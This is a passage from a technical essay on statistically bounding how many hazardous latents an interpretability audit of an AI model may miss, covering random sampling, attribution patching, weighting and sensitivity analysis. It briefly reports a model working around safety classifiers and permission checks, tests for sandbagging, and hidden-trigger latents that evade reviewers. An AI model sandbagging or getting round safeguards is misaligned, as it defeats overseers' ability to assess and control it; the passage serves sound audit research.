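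Some of the misbehaviour that developers care about is this rare. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses during internal use. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a random sample of 500 responses would have less than a 5% chance of containing a case. The sample would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance.

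To find even rarer events, developers scan everything with a filter that takes little compute. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was mistakenly connected to the open internet. Software searched a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A random sample of 3,000 from those 9.2 million would have had about a 0.13% chance of including any of the four. A scan can miss incidents that leave none of the expected signs, but checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would put an upper limit on how common such incidents are likely to be.

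### Two kinds of evidence in one system card

The Fable 5.1 card contains one analysis that supports a limit of this kind and one that doesn't. In the first, Anthropic looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It drew 500 transcripts at random from automated tests of whether the model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and 300 from automated cybersecurity tests. The weapons transcripts came from a version without safeguards, since the ordinary version tends to refuse such requests. A grader model rated every transcript for signs that the model had considered sandbagging or done it, and gave none more than 1 out of 10.

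Anthropic doesn't state upper limits, but they can be calculated from the sample sizes. With 95% confidence, no more than 0.6% of the weapons transcripts and 1% of the cybersecurity transcripts would get a higher rating. That is precise enough for the purpose, because if the model had deliberately failed 0.6% of its attempts, its success rate would have dropped by at most 0.6 percentage points, which would hardly change anyone's view of what it can do.

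The weak point is the grader. If it recognises only a share $s$ of the transcripts that contain sandbagging, the limit becomes

$$q \lesssim \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

The limits double to 1.2% and 2% if the grader catches only half of them, and there is no limit if it catches none. This grader judged only the transcripts, so it could miss sandbagging that appears only in the activations, as awareness of being evaluated sometimes did.

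The card's analysis of activations might detect such sandbagging, but it covered only flagged transcripts, so even finding none would not have limited how common sandbagging could be in the rest. If the auditors ran the same investigator on 300 randomly chosen transcripts and it found nothing, they could say that at most 1% of transcripts contain the kind of concealed reasoning it can detect.

### Latents that resist explanation

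A random draw ensures that reviewers look at a latent, but they may not be able to make sense of it. If they judge 2,700 of the 3,000 sampled latents harmless and can't explain the other 300, the random sample has a nonresponse problem too.

Excluding the 300 unexplained latents, a tenth of the sample, gives a limit of 3/2,700, or 0.11%. This assumes that they are no more hazardous than the others, which is doubtful, because a mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger would leave reviewers with few examples to work from. If all 300 might be hazardous, the limit is about 11%, or 98,000 latents, which is about a hundred times higher.

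The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a remedy for this in 1946, when surveys by post were cheap but many people did not reply. They suggested posting the questionnaire to the whole sample, then choosing some of the people who had not replied at random and sending interviewers to them. Interviews cost far more than stamps, so the survey could afford them only for a subsample. The estimate combines the two groups according to their size:

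$$\hat q = \frac{n_1}{n}\,\hat q_1 + \frac{n_2}{n}\,\hat q_2$$

Here $n_1$ people answered by post, $n_2$ did not, and $\hat q_2$ is the rate among those whom the interviewers reached.

Reviewers could choose 100 of the 300 unexplained latents at random and study them with every method available, such as amplifying them, searching for new text that activates them, or retraining the SAE to see what reappears. If an ordinary judgement takes ten minutes and a full study takes ten hours, the 3,000 ordinary judgements take 500 hours and the 100 full studies take another 1,000. Fully studying all 300 latents would take 3,000 hours.

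If all 100 turn out harmless, then in the worst case all remaining hazards are among the latents that resist explanation. By the rule of three, at most 3% of those latents are hazardous. They make up about a tenth of the dictionary, so at most about 0.3% of the whole dictionary is hazardous, or 2,700 latents. That limit is three times the one from a fully explained sample, because each latent in the follow-up represents three that resisted explanation.

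All this depends on the full study succeeding. If ten of the 100 latents still can't be explained, there could be another 9,000 hazardous latents, even before allowing for sampling error. Follow-up helps least where the tools are weakest. Attribution graphs, for example, left most prompts unexplained.

### Drawing large features more often

So far every latent has had the same chance of selection, even though some affect the model's answers far more than others. Financial auditors face a similar problem with invoices, since an error in a large one matters more, so they sample dollars rather than invoices. Suppose a company's invoices add up to $30 million and the auditors want 300 draws. They line up the invoices, pick a random starting dollar in the first $100,000, and take every 100,000th dollar after it. They then check each invoice that contains a chosen dollar. An invoice for $1,000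 has a 1% chance of selection, and one for $100,000 or more is certain to be checked.

To do the same with latents, auditors need a size $m_i$ for each one, measured before the review, such as its total effect on the model's predictions over a large body of text. They then draw latents in proportion to size:

$$P(\text{draw latent } i) = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

If 3,000 draws made in this way are all clean, then by the rule of three, hazardous latents together account for at most 0.1% of the total measured effect, however many there are. The fixed-interval method is certain to select any latent that has more than 1/3,000 of the total, whereas an equal-chance sample of 3,000 would miss it 299 times out of 300.

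Financial auditors know that sampling by size is good at catching amounts recorded as too large, but that a debt recorded as too small, or left out, has little or no chance of selection. Similarly, sampling by size can miss a latent whose measured size is far too low. A latent that responds to a secret trigger has almost no effect on ordinary text, so sampling by size is even less likely to find it than sampling with equal chances. Auditors could divide their draws between the two methods, but each would then give a looser limit.

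### Testing every component at once

A measured size can also be too low because researchers often approximate the effect of each part of a model, since measuring every true effect takes a lot of compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied one such approximation at Google DeepMind and devised a random test for what it misses. They worked with neurons and parts of attention heads rather than SAE latents, and counted each one separately at every token.

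The true effect comes from activation patching. Researchers run the model on two prompts, for example one asking for Barcelona's country and one asking for Beijing's. They then repeat the Barcelona run with a single component's activation replaced by its value from the Beijing run. The component's effect is the change in the loss on the correct answer, "Spain":

$$I(c) = L(\text{run with } c \text{ replaced}) - L(\text{original run})$$

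Patching each component takes a separate run. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch.

Attribution patching, or AtP, avoids this by treating the model as if it were linear. It multiplies the change in each component's activation by the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as that activation changes:

$$\hat I(c) = (a_{\text{Beijing}} - a_{\text{Barcelona}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

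Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every component. Researchers can then check the top-ranked components by patching them directly. This exposes estimates that are too high, but it misses components left out of the top ranks because their estimates were too low.

One cause of such misses is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the loss by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the linear estimate makes the second part 10% too large, the total comes out as 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Another cause is attention that is already close to 0% or 100%, where the gradient is nearly zero even though a large change would matter. The improved version, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights and repeats the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time switched off, to separate effects that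 would otherwise cancel. Kramár and colleagues found that this reduced the misses, but they could not guarantee that none remained.

They therefore added a diagnostic that sets aside the 1,024 components AtP\* ranks highest and puts an upper limit on the largest effect among the others. Each round randomly selects components from the whole model, including the top-ranked ones, giving each a small probability $p$ of selection, such as 1%. It patches the selected components together and records the change in loss. After many rounds, each component has two averages of this change, $\bar i_+$ from the rounds in which it was patched and $\bar i_-$ from the rounds in which it was not. Every other component is equally likely to be patched in either set of rounds, so if effects simply add up, the other components cancel out apart from noise, and $\bar i_+ - \bar i_-$ estimates the component's own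 effect.

The last step is a one-sided Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups are equally variable. Researchers usually test whether an effect exists. Here they start from the hypothesis that a component's effect is at least some threshold $\theta$, and try to reject it:

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar i_+ - \bar i_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}}$$

Here $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations in the two groups, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of rounds. A large $t$ means that the observed difference would be surprisingly small if the true effect were $\theta$. The limit for the whole model is the smallest $\theta$ that the test rejects for every remaining component. This procedure doesn't need the usual correction for testing many components at once, because if one component does exceed $\theta$, the overall conclusion is wrong only if that component's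 own test wrongly rejects $\theta$, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

With 10,000 rounds and $p$ at 1%, each component is patched about 100 times. If the measured change has a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator is about 0.05, and a component with an observed difference of 0.03 gets a limit of about 0.11. But the component with the largest observed difference sets the limit for the model. Among a million components with no effect, the largest observed difference would be about 0.25 by chance alone, which gives a limit of roughly 0.33. Reducing that limit by a factor of ten would take a hundred times as many rounds.

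Kramár and colleagues tried the diagnostic on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, in cases where they had also measured the true effects. In one case, a component with a large effect was missing from the top 1,024, and the limit settled near the true size of that effect fairly early. In another, there was no such component, and the limit kept falling as they added rounds. When they averaged over a set of prompts, the diagnostic took far less computation than patching the top 1,024 components on every prompt.

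This avoids the main weakness of random draws. A sample of 3,000 latents will almost certainly miss a single hazardous one among 900,000, but random subsets test every component about 100 times. However, the test measures only effects on the chosen prompts. A component that responds to a trigger absent from those prompts will show no effect, and Kramár and colleagues note that even a component that matters for a single name in their set gets a low average effect. The test also relies on the components' effects being additive.

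### When effects do not add up

Additivity means that patching a set of components changes the loss by the sum of their separate effects. Kramár and colleagues worked out what happens if pairs of components also interact. With $\sigma_{cd}$ for the extra effect of patching $c$ and $d$ together, the expected estimate is

$$E[\hat I(c)] = I(c) + p \sum_{d \neq c} \sigma_{cd}$$

Small interactions can matter if there are enough of them. A component with a true effect of 0.1 might have an interaction of −0.0001 with each of 100,000 others. These interactions sum to −10, so at $p$ = 1% they shift the estimate by −0.1, to zero. Lowering $p$ to 0.1% raises the estimate to 0.09, but each component is then patched in only about ten of the 10,000 rounds, which makes the noise roughly three times as large.

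Interactions in real models can be much stronger. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about John giving a drink to someone, and the right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary". Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name, which starts at 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

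The diagnostic would miss a backup that stays idle until all three primary heads are gone. If each head counts as one component and $p$ is 1%, all three are patched together in one round in a million, so 10,000 rounds will almost certainly not include that combination. The result would be correct for the intact model, where the backup has no effect. But an auditor who then disabled the primary heads, expecting the behaviour to stop, would find that it continued because the backup had taken over.

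Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model are not always enough to distinguish such a backup from a component that does nothing. AtP\* with its layer-by-layer correction ranked a known backup above another head only 66.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their own method, which measures how much each head's effect grows when the primary heads are removed, did so 94.1% of the time. Comparing AtP\* estimates before and after the removal did almost as well, at 93.8%, so the gain comes more from the comparison than from how the effects are measured. However, researchers have to know beforehand which heads to remove. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method identified the backups no better than chance.

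*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that many later components that look like backups were already counteracting the removed component before the removal. If a component adds 5 to an answer and a later one responds by subtracting 3, deleting the first removes both effects, so the answer changes by only 2. On this account, the deletion understates what the component contributed, even though nothing has replaced it.

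*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly adding individual effects can fail for large sets. On the same kind of sentence, patching all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small did less damage than patching only the 26 heads known to perform the task. The paper also suggests a way to detect the problem in advance. Researchers can compare the effect of putting an altered activation into the original run with that of putting an original activation into the altered run. Without interactions, the two effects are the same. The two methods ranked heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the task with names, when the prompts differed more, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Auditors who use random subsets should therefore choose prompt pairs that differ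 as little as possible and compare both directions on a few components first.

### Random checks on cheap estimates

Later research has also improved the estimates used to choose which components to check. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of AtP's error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a change, which the corrections in AtP\* largely ignore. They calculate a correction from the curvature of that response and compare it with the original estimate. If AtP gives a component an effect of 0.1 and the curvature adds 0.2, the estimate is unreliable, and researchers can correct it to 0.3 without patching. The correction cut the error by up to 82% on a model with 8 billion parameters. The result is still an approximation, and their estimated bound on the remaining error is not guaranteed to hold. It held for 82% of the cases they checked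 on GPT-2 and 95% on a small Gemma model.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang returned to random sampling in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026). They were limited to 256 exact measurements in each layer of a model. They used some of these on a random sample of neurons, instead of following the obvious plan of using them all on the neurons with the largest AtP estimates. To draw the sample, they divided the neurons into eight groups by estimated effect and picked a few at random from each group. They then calculated the median error of AtP in the sample, shifted all the unmeasured estimates by this amount, and used the remaining measurements on the top-ranked neurons.

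On Gemma-2-9B this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with the obvious plan, for the same computing time. They also tried taking the median error from the top-ranked neurons and applying it to the others. This made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings, and on one task it nearly doubled the error:

| Average error relative to checking only the top-ranked neurons | Names task | Factual recall | Singular or plural |
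|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the rest using the top-ranked neurons | 1.93 | 0.97 | 1.80 |
| Correct the rest using a random sample | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

This is direct evidence from a language model that the components researchers would naturally examine first can be a poor guide to the others. But it concerns errors in estimated effects, so it doesn't show that the same is true of hazards.

A selected sample misleads only some of the time. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used earlier prompts to correct their estimates of each attention head's average effect, and measured mainly the heads with large estimates. This cut the error by 75 to 79% on factual recall. On the names task, it raised the error by 52% in one of the two models, an increase they attribute to selection bias. An auditor without exact measurements for comparison would not have known which result to expect.

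This method uses the random sample to estimate a typical error. 32 or 64 measurements are enough for that, but far too few to find a single neuron whose effect AtP has badly underestimated. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, a random sample of 64 would include that neuron about 0.4% of the time.

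## When can the examined features stand in for the rest?

Auditors often have no random sample, only the latents that reviewers picked for other reasons. Those latents can still represent the rest if the data are missing at random. Among latents alike in the recorded properties $X$, the examined and the unexamined are then equally likely to be hazardous:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X, R=1) = P(Y=1 \mid X, R=0)$$

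Every kind of latent must also have had some chance of examination, a requirement that statisticians call positivity.

### Weighting by the chance of examination

Suppose the auditors in the running example divide the dictionary by how often latents fire. Frequency is a natural choice, because it predicts which features an SAE finds in the first place. The 100,000 examined latents and the 20 hazards then break down like this:

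| | Frequent latents | Rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| In the dictionary | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Examined | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Hazardous among the examined | 4 | 16 |
| Chance of examination | 40% | 2.5% |
| Latents that each examined one represents | 2.5 | 40 |

The estimated total is

$$4 \times 2.5 + 16 \times 40 = 10 + 640 = 650$$

Simple proportion gave an estimate of 200 hazardous latents. This was too low because four fifths of the examined latents were frequent, and frequent latents were hazardous only a sixteenth as often as rare ones.

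This is inverse-probability weighting, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed for surveys in 1952. In general, with $\pi(X_i)$ for the chance that reviewers examine a latent with properties $X_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat T_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_i \frac{R_i\,Y_i}{\pi(X_i)}$$

If the data are missing at random and the auditors have the right $\pi$, this estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can still be far off. For a count of 16, the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 26, so the rare group could hold from 370 to 1,040 hazardous latents. Finding one more hazard among the examined rare latents would have added 40 to the estimated total, compared with 2.5 for one more among the frequent latents.

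The weighted estimate can be far too low when some latents had almost no chance of being examined. Suppose half of the 800,000 rare latents are very rare, and reviewers examined 100 of those 400,000 and found no hazards. Treating the two halves as separate groups would lower the estimate from 650 to about 330. But by the rule of three, up to 3% of the very rare latents, or 12,000, could be hazardous. The original estimate of 650 avoided this problem only by assuming that very rare latents are hazardous as often as other rare ones.

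Researchers can also exclude a group entirely without meaning to, and weighting can't correct for that. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studied a model that predicts protein structure, validated latents only if they fired on at least 20 residues, the building blocks of a protein. The rule excluded 5 of 141 latents, including 2 of the 17 that had counted as interpretable.

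### Predicting the missing judgements

Auditors can instead use the examined latents to learn how hazard depends on the recorded properties, then predict it for every latent. Statisticians call this imputation. If $\hat m(X_i)$ is the predicted probability that a latent with properties $X_i$ is hazardous, the estimate is

$$\hat T_{\text{imputed}} = \sum_i \hat m(X_i)$$

Its accuracy depends on $\hat m$ and doesn't require knowing how reviewers chose the latents, as long as the data are missing at random. With only two groups, $\hat m$ is 1 in 20,000 for frequent latents and 1 in 1,250 for rare ones, and the total is again 650. The two methods differ once auditors record so many properties that few latents share the same combination, because auditors then need a statistical model for either $\pi$ or $\hat m$, and that model may be wrong.

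An experiment in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable predictions can be for rare categories. Three experts each spent about two hours sorting latents from an SAE on Gemma-2-9B into five categories, and a classifier extended each expert's judgements to all 16,384 latents. The totals for well-explained latents were fairly close, between 7,319 and 8,403. But the totals for one of the rarer categories, latents whose explanations missed a surface pattern such as a shared prefix, were 70, 820 and 1,187. The experts had labelled only 3, 4 and 6 examples of that category by hand, respectively, and an audit may well have just as few examples of a particular hazard.

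Kim and colleagues also compared the labels with a reference set, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. That gap may exaggerate how badly the classifier does on ordinary latents, because the reference set contained only latents that at least one expert had labelled, and the software had steered the experts towards ambiguous ones. One expert suggested also checking a random sample of the latents that the classifier labelled with confidence, which would have given a fairer figure.

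### Using both models

A doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses weighting to correct their errors:

$$\hat T_{\text{DR}} = \sum_i \hat m(X_i) + \sum_i \frac{R_i\,\bigl(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\bigr)}{\hat\pi(X_i)}$$

It is right, apart from chance, if either $\hat m$ or $\hat\pi$ is right. Suppose the auditors forget about frequency when they make the predictions, and assign every latent a probability of 0.0002. The predictions then add up to 200. Among the examined frequent latents they predict 16 hazards where reviewers found 4, an error of −12. Among the rare ones they predict 4 where reviewers found 16, an error of +12. Weighting the errors gives

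$$200 + (-12 \times 2.5) + (12 \times 40) = 200 - 30 + 480 = 650$$

If the auditors instead have the right predictions but assume that every latent had a 10% chance of being examined, the errors in each group are zero, so the total is still 650. If they make both mistakes, the errors of −12 and +12 get the same weight and cancel, so the total is 200.

In practice both models are usually a little wrong. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated this with artificial data in which half the people responded. The true average was 210, but the respondents' average was 200. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the relevant properties, yet the resulting models looked trustworthy, and their fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models. Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each, the errors were:

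| Method | Root-mean-square error, models right | Root-mean-square error, models slightly wrong | Median error, models slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | 1.8 | 12.1 | 2.8 |
| Averaging within five groups with similar response chances | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Imputation by regression | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Doubly robust, as in the formula above | 1.2 | 157 | 5.3 |

The 157 comes from occasional samples in which a few people received enormous weights, but the doubly robust estimator also had the largest median error. Other doubly robust formulas did better, although none improved on plain regression. Kang and Schafer warn that this is a single example, and regression did well partly because the distorted properties still predicted the outcome well. Auditors seldom have such good predictors of hazard. An audit that examines 10% of latents is also likely to have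 larger weights than the simulation, in which half the people responded. Auditors could at least publish the largest weights, so that readers can see how much of the total depends on a few latents.

### Why the examined latents can't confirm the assumption

All these methods assume that the 780,000 unexamined rare latents are hazardous as often as the 20,000 examined ones. The audit's records can't confirm this because they only contain the rate for the examined latents, and even a model that fits those latents perfectly can't supply the other rate. If reviewers were more or less likely to choose a rare latent because it was hazardous, the estimate of 650 could be too high or too low.

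Jiang and Ding show that outside knowledge can sometimes refute such an assumption even when the data alone can't. Because HIV infection is permanent, later tests can reveal some of the results missing from their survey. If too many of those are negative, the missing cases can't have had the same infection rate as the others. An auditor could run a similar check on a model whose weights no longer change, because a latent that is hazardous next year was already hazardous during the audit.

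If the assumption holds, the 780,000 unexamined rare latents contain about 624 hazards, or about 1,010 at the upper end of the interval. If a second team searched them and found 2,000, that would refute the assumption however the team searched, provided both teams judge hazards by the same standard. Finding only 50 would neither confirm nor refute it, since the team might have missed the rest.

As another partial check, survey researchers compare people who answered at once with people who answered only after several reminders. The idea, which dates to 1939 and is called the continuum of resistance, is that reluctant respondents resemble people who never respond. An auditor could record how long each latent took to explain and make a similar comparison. Suppose that 15,000 of the 20,000 examined rare latents were quick to explain and included 6 hazards, while the other 5,000 were slow and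 included 10. The slow latents were then hazardous five times as often. If the unexamined rare latents resemble the slow ones, 1,560 of them are hazardous, rather than 624.

A difference like that is a warning, but finding no difference is weak reassurance. *Revisiting the continuum of resistance model in the digital age* tested the idea on an online health survey in Norway with a response rate of 41.5%. People who needed two reminders reported much the same health as people who answered within a week. The largest gap on any health measure was 2.6 percentage points, for weekly drinking. Yet 52% of respondents had a university or college education, compared with 35% of the county's residents, and an earlier survey in the same county had found more illness among people who did not respond. In other surveys, monthly binge drinking was 21 to 68% more common among late respondents, so the check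 works only in some surveys.

In an audit, latents can go unexamined simply because nobody got to them, so they need not be difficult. Difficult latents are a better guide to those that reviewers tried to explain and gave up on. Reviewers may also judge difficult latents less accurately, so a higher hazard rate among them could partly reflect mistakes. Similarly, according to a National Academies report on survey nonresponse, efforts to win over reluctant people can lower the quality of the answers and may even increase bias.

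### High coverage is weak evidence

A reader might hope that high coverage would make the assumption less important. A National Academies volume gives the approximate relation for surveys, which in an audit's terms is

$$\text{bias} = (\text{share unexamined}) \times (\text{rate among examined} - \text{rate among unexamined})$$

If the true total is 650, 0.07% of the unexamined latents are hazardous, compared with 0.02% of the examined ones. The bias is 0.9 × (0.02% − 0.07%), or −0.045 percentage points, which is the difference between 200 and 650 in a million.

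Coverage determines only the first factor, and examining more latents can make the second one worse. Suppose the auditors then examine the remaining 120,000 frequent latents and find the expected 6 hazards. Coverage rises from 10% to 22%, and they have now found 26 hazards among 220,000 latents. Scaling up in proportion gives an estimated total of 118, which is further from 650 than the previous estimate.

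In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled evidence from many surveys and found that the response rate was a poor guide to bias. Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey, which have similar response rates. Similarly, an audit could be representative for latents about insults but badly unrepresentative for latents that respond to a secret trigger. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, re-examined the same data and found important differences between surveys as well. They argue that raising response rates can reduce the average bias across a survey's questions. Higher audit coverage is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't show that a particular hazard rate is close to the truth.

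### Automatic labels for every latent

How often a latent fires is weak evidence of what it represents. For more relevant evidence, a language model can read the description of every latent and flag those that sound hazardous. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a language model read published descriptions of latents and marked 11,470 as related to safety. Of these, 8,718 fired on one of the paper's text collections. A different procedure in the same paper identified 54,390 safety latents on that collection. The count depends heavily on the method, so auditors can't report the number of flags as the number of hazards.

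Prediction-powered inference corrects such labels with a small set of careful judgements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it from older survey methods. Let $F_i = 1$ if the language model flags latent $i$, let $M$ be the number of unexamined latents, and let reviewers carefully judge a random sample of $n$ of them. The estimated hazard rate is

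$$\hat q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} (F_i - Y_i)$$

The first term is the share of flagged latents, and the second removes the average error of the flags. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes this estimator as a special case of correcting predictions by weighting, in which every unit has the same chance of examination. In its original form, the estimator is not doubly robust in the usual sense, because it can be wrong if that chance depends on the recorded properties. Here the auditors drew the sample at random, so the estimate is right on average however poor the flags are. The flags must come from a model that did not learn from the sampled judgements. Reusing those judgements, which Song and colleagues call double-dipping, makes the errors look smaller than they are and the interval too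 narrow.

Accurate predictions narrow the interval, but they are hard to get when hazards are rare. Suppose 630 of the 900,000 unexamined latents are hazardous, and the language model flags 80% of these along with 1% of the harmless ones, for about 9,500 flags in all. A random sample of 30,000 might contain 21 hazards, 17 of them flagged, and 300 false alarms. The formula would then give an estimate of 620 hazards, with a margin of error of about 1,000. If the auditors ignored the flags and multiplied the 21 hazards by 30, they would get 630, with a margin of about 270.

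The flags do harm here because the number of false alarms in the sample varies by chance far more than the number of hazards does. Song and colleagues give the general condition for predictions to help when the sample is a small part of the whole:

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) < 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, F)$$

For a rare hazard and a yes-or-no flag, this roughly means that more than half of the flags must be correct. In the example, about one in twenty is correct. *PPI++* (2023) avoids the loss by multiplying the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, which it chooses from the data. With the best weight in the example, about 0.05, the interval is only about 2% narrower than without the flags.

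Auditors gain more by using the flags to decide which latents to examine. Still judging 30,000 in total, they could judge all 9,500 flagged latents and a random 20,500 of the unflagged ones. They would then apply inverse-probability weighting, counting each flagged latent once and each sampled unflagged latent about 43 times. This reduces the margin of error from about 270 to about 145.

### When the labels miss the hazards

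The labels might fail on the latents that matter. If the language model in the example flagged none of the 630 hazards, the sample's 20,500 unflagged latents would still contain about 15 of them. The estimate would be right on average, but its margin would grow to about 325, somewhat larger than if the auditors had ignored the flags. Without the random sample of unflagged latents, the error could be much larger.

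Without that sample, they could be badly wrong and not know it. Suppose 1,000 latents are hazardous but only 500 of them have alarming labels, and reviewers check only latents with alarming labels. Even if they remove every false alarm, they will still report only 500. *Less is Enough* (2026) checked automatic labels in this one-sided way. A language model selected latents as relevant to a task, such as detecting toxic text, and people confirmed 84 to 86% of a random sample of them. This shows that most of the selected latents were relevant, but not how many relevant latents the language model missed.

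Failures can be concentrated in one type of latent. When Kim and colleagues sorted latents using automatic scores alone, they misclassified 58% of those that fired on no coherent pattern as well explained. To a reviewer, a hazard with an unfamiliar trigger could also look like a latent with no coherent pattern.

High agreement between people and language models doesn't rule this out. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and human annotators agreed 97.3% of the time when predicting where latents would fire, but the test covered only 30 latents. Overall agreement is even less informative when hazards are rare. If 650 latents in a million are hazardous, a language model that calls every latent harmless agrees with perfect reviewers 99.9% of the time.

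*SAFER* (2025) used a better design, drawing 500 latents at random from an SAE and having both GPT-4o and people rate how relevant each was to safety. No pair of ratings differed by more than two points on a scale that goes up to 5. By the rule of three, larger disagreements could still affect up to 0.6% of latents, or 6,000 in a dictionary of a million. At the hazard rate in the running example, a random 500 would most likely contain no hazardous latents, in which case the comparison could not show how well the labels detect them.

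A random sample also can't correct an error that the reviewers share with the language model. If both assess a latent from the same few passages, and none contains the trigger, both will label it harmless and the correction term will be zero. The reviewers therefore need evidence that the language model did not use.

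## How different would the unexamined features have to be to change the conclusion?

Sensitivity analysis falls between assuming that the unexamined latents resemble similar examined ones and assuming nothing about them. Auditors let the unexamined latents differ from the examined ones by a stated amount, recompute the conclusion, and repeat with larger amounts until the conclusion changes.

### Finding the tipping point

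Let $k$ be the hazard rate among the unexamined latents divided by the rate among the examined ones. In the running example the examined rate is 0.0002, so the total is

$$T = 20 + 900{,}000 \times 0.0002\,k = 20 + 180\,k$$

If the two groups are alike, $k$ is 1 and the total is 200. Suppose the developer decided in advance to tolerate up to 1,000 hazardous latents. The model then fails if $k$ is above 980/180, or about 5.4. It passes with a total of 560 if hazardous latents are three times as common in the unexamined group as in the examined one, but fails with a total of 1,820 if they are ten times as common.

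The audit's records are not enough to determine $k$. But people can offer evidence about whether the unexamined latents could be more than five times as hazardous as the examined ones, and that question is easier to discuss than whether the data are missing at random.

A tipping point can look safer than it is if auditors haven't first used what they know. Rare latents were 16 times as hazardous as frequent ones, and most of the unexamined latents are rare, which alone makes the unexamined group 3.5 times as hazardous. If $k$ now compares only latents of similar frequency, the total is

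$$T = 20 + 630\,k$$

and it passes 1,000 when $k$ is about 1.6. Frequency had already used up most of the apparent margin of 5.4. Chance could use up the rest, because the upper end of the 95% interval for rare latents is also about 1.6 times the estimate.

Knowing why latents went unexamined can move the tipping point the other way. Jiang and Ding suggest repeating an analysis while counting more or fewer of the reasons for missing data as random. In the earlier audit that took latents in random order, $k$ applies only to the 10,000 that reviewers set aside as too hard to interpret, out of the 110,000 they reached:

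$$T = \frac{20 + 2k}{110{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

The total now passes 1,000 only when $k$ reaches 45. Without the assumption that the order was random, the required $k$ falls back to 5.4.

### Pattern-mixture models in clinical trials

These formulas are simple pattern-mixture models. Such a model treats the population as a mixture of observed and missing cases and links the two groups with a parameter that the data can't determine. Medical statisticians use them when patients leave a trial before the final measurement. The National Research Council (2010), in *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials*, writes the link as

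$$\mu_{\text{missing}} = \mu_{\text{observed}} + \Delta$$

where each $\mu$ is an average outcome. Setting $\Delta$ to zero amounts to assuming that the data are missing at random. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts add $\Delta$ to the logarithm of the odds instead, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With rare hazards, that version of $\Delta$ is almost exactly the logarithm of $k$.

Suppose 200 patients take a drug and 200 take a placebo, and 50 drop out of each group. Of the 150 left in each, 90 improve on the drug and 75 on the placebo, or 60% against 50%. If 50% of the placebo dropouts also improved, the drug's advantage disappears if only 10 of the 50 drug dropouts did. Doctors can ask whether a rate of 20% among those patients is believable, given the 60% among those who stayed. Statisticians often look for the point at which the difference stops being statistically significant,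 which comes before the difference disappears.

A trial needs a separate $\Delta$ for each group, because patients may leave the drug group for different reasons than the placebo group. Auditors comparing two versions of an AI model likewise need a separate $k$ for each version. Suppose they examine 10% of each version's million latents and find 40 hazards in the old version and 20 in the new. If $k$ is the same for both, the new version has half as many hazards, whatever $k$ is. But if $k$ is 1 for the old version and more than about 2.1 for the new one, the new version has more hazards. Training pressure that made hazards harder to notice could raise $k$ for the new version.

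Tipping-point analysis is now an ordinary part of drug trials. The National Research Council recommended in 2010 that trial reports always include a sensitivity analysis. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Oodally, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers trials that measure the time until an event, where some patients withdraw before it occurs. Xu (2026), at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, fills in the missing measurements several times, shifts the filled-in values by an amount that depends on how long ago the patient stopped treatment, and reruns the trial's main analysis on each completed dataset. An auditor could similarly use a larger $k$ for rarer latents, if there were reason to think that reviewers miss more hazards among the rarest.

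### Meng's identity

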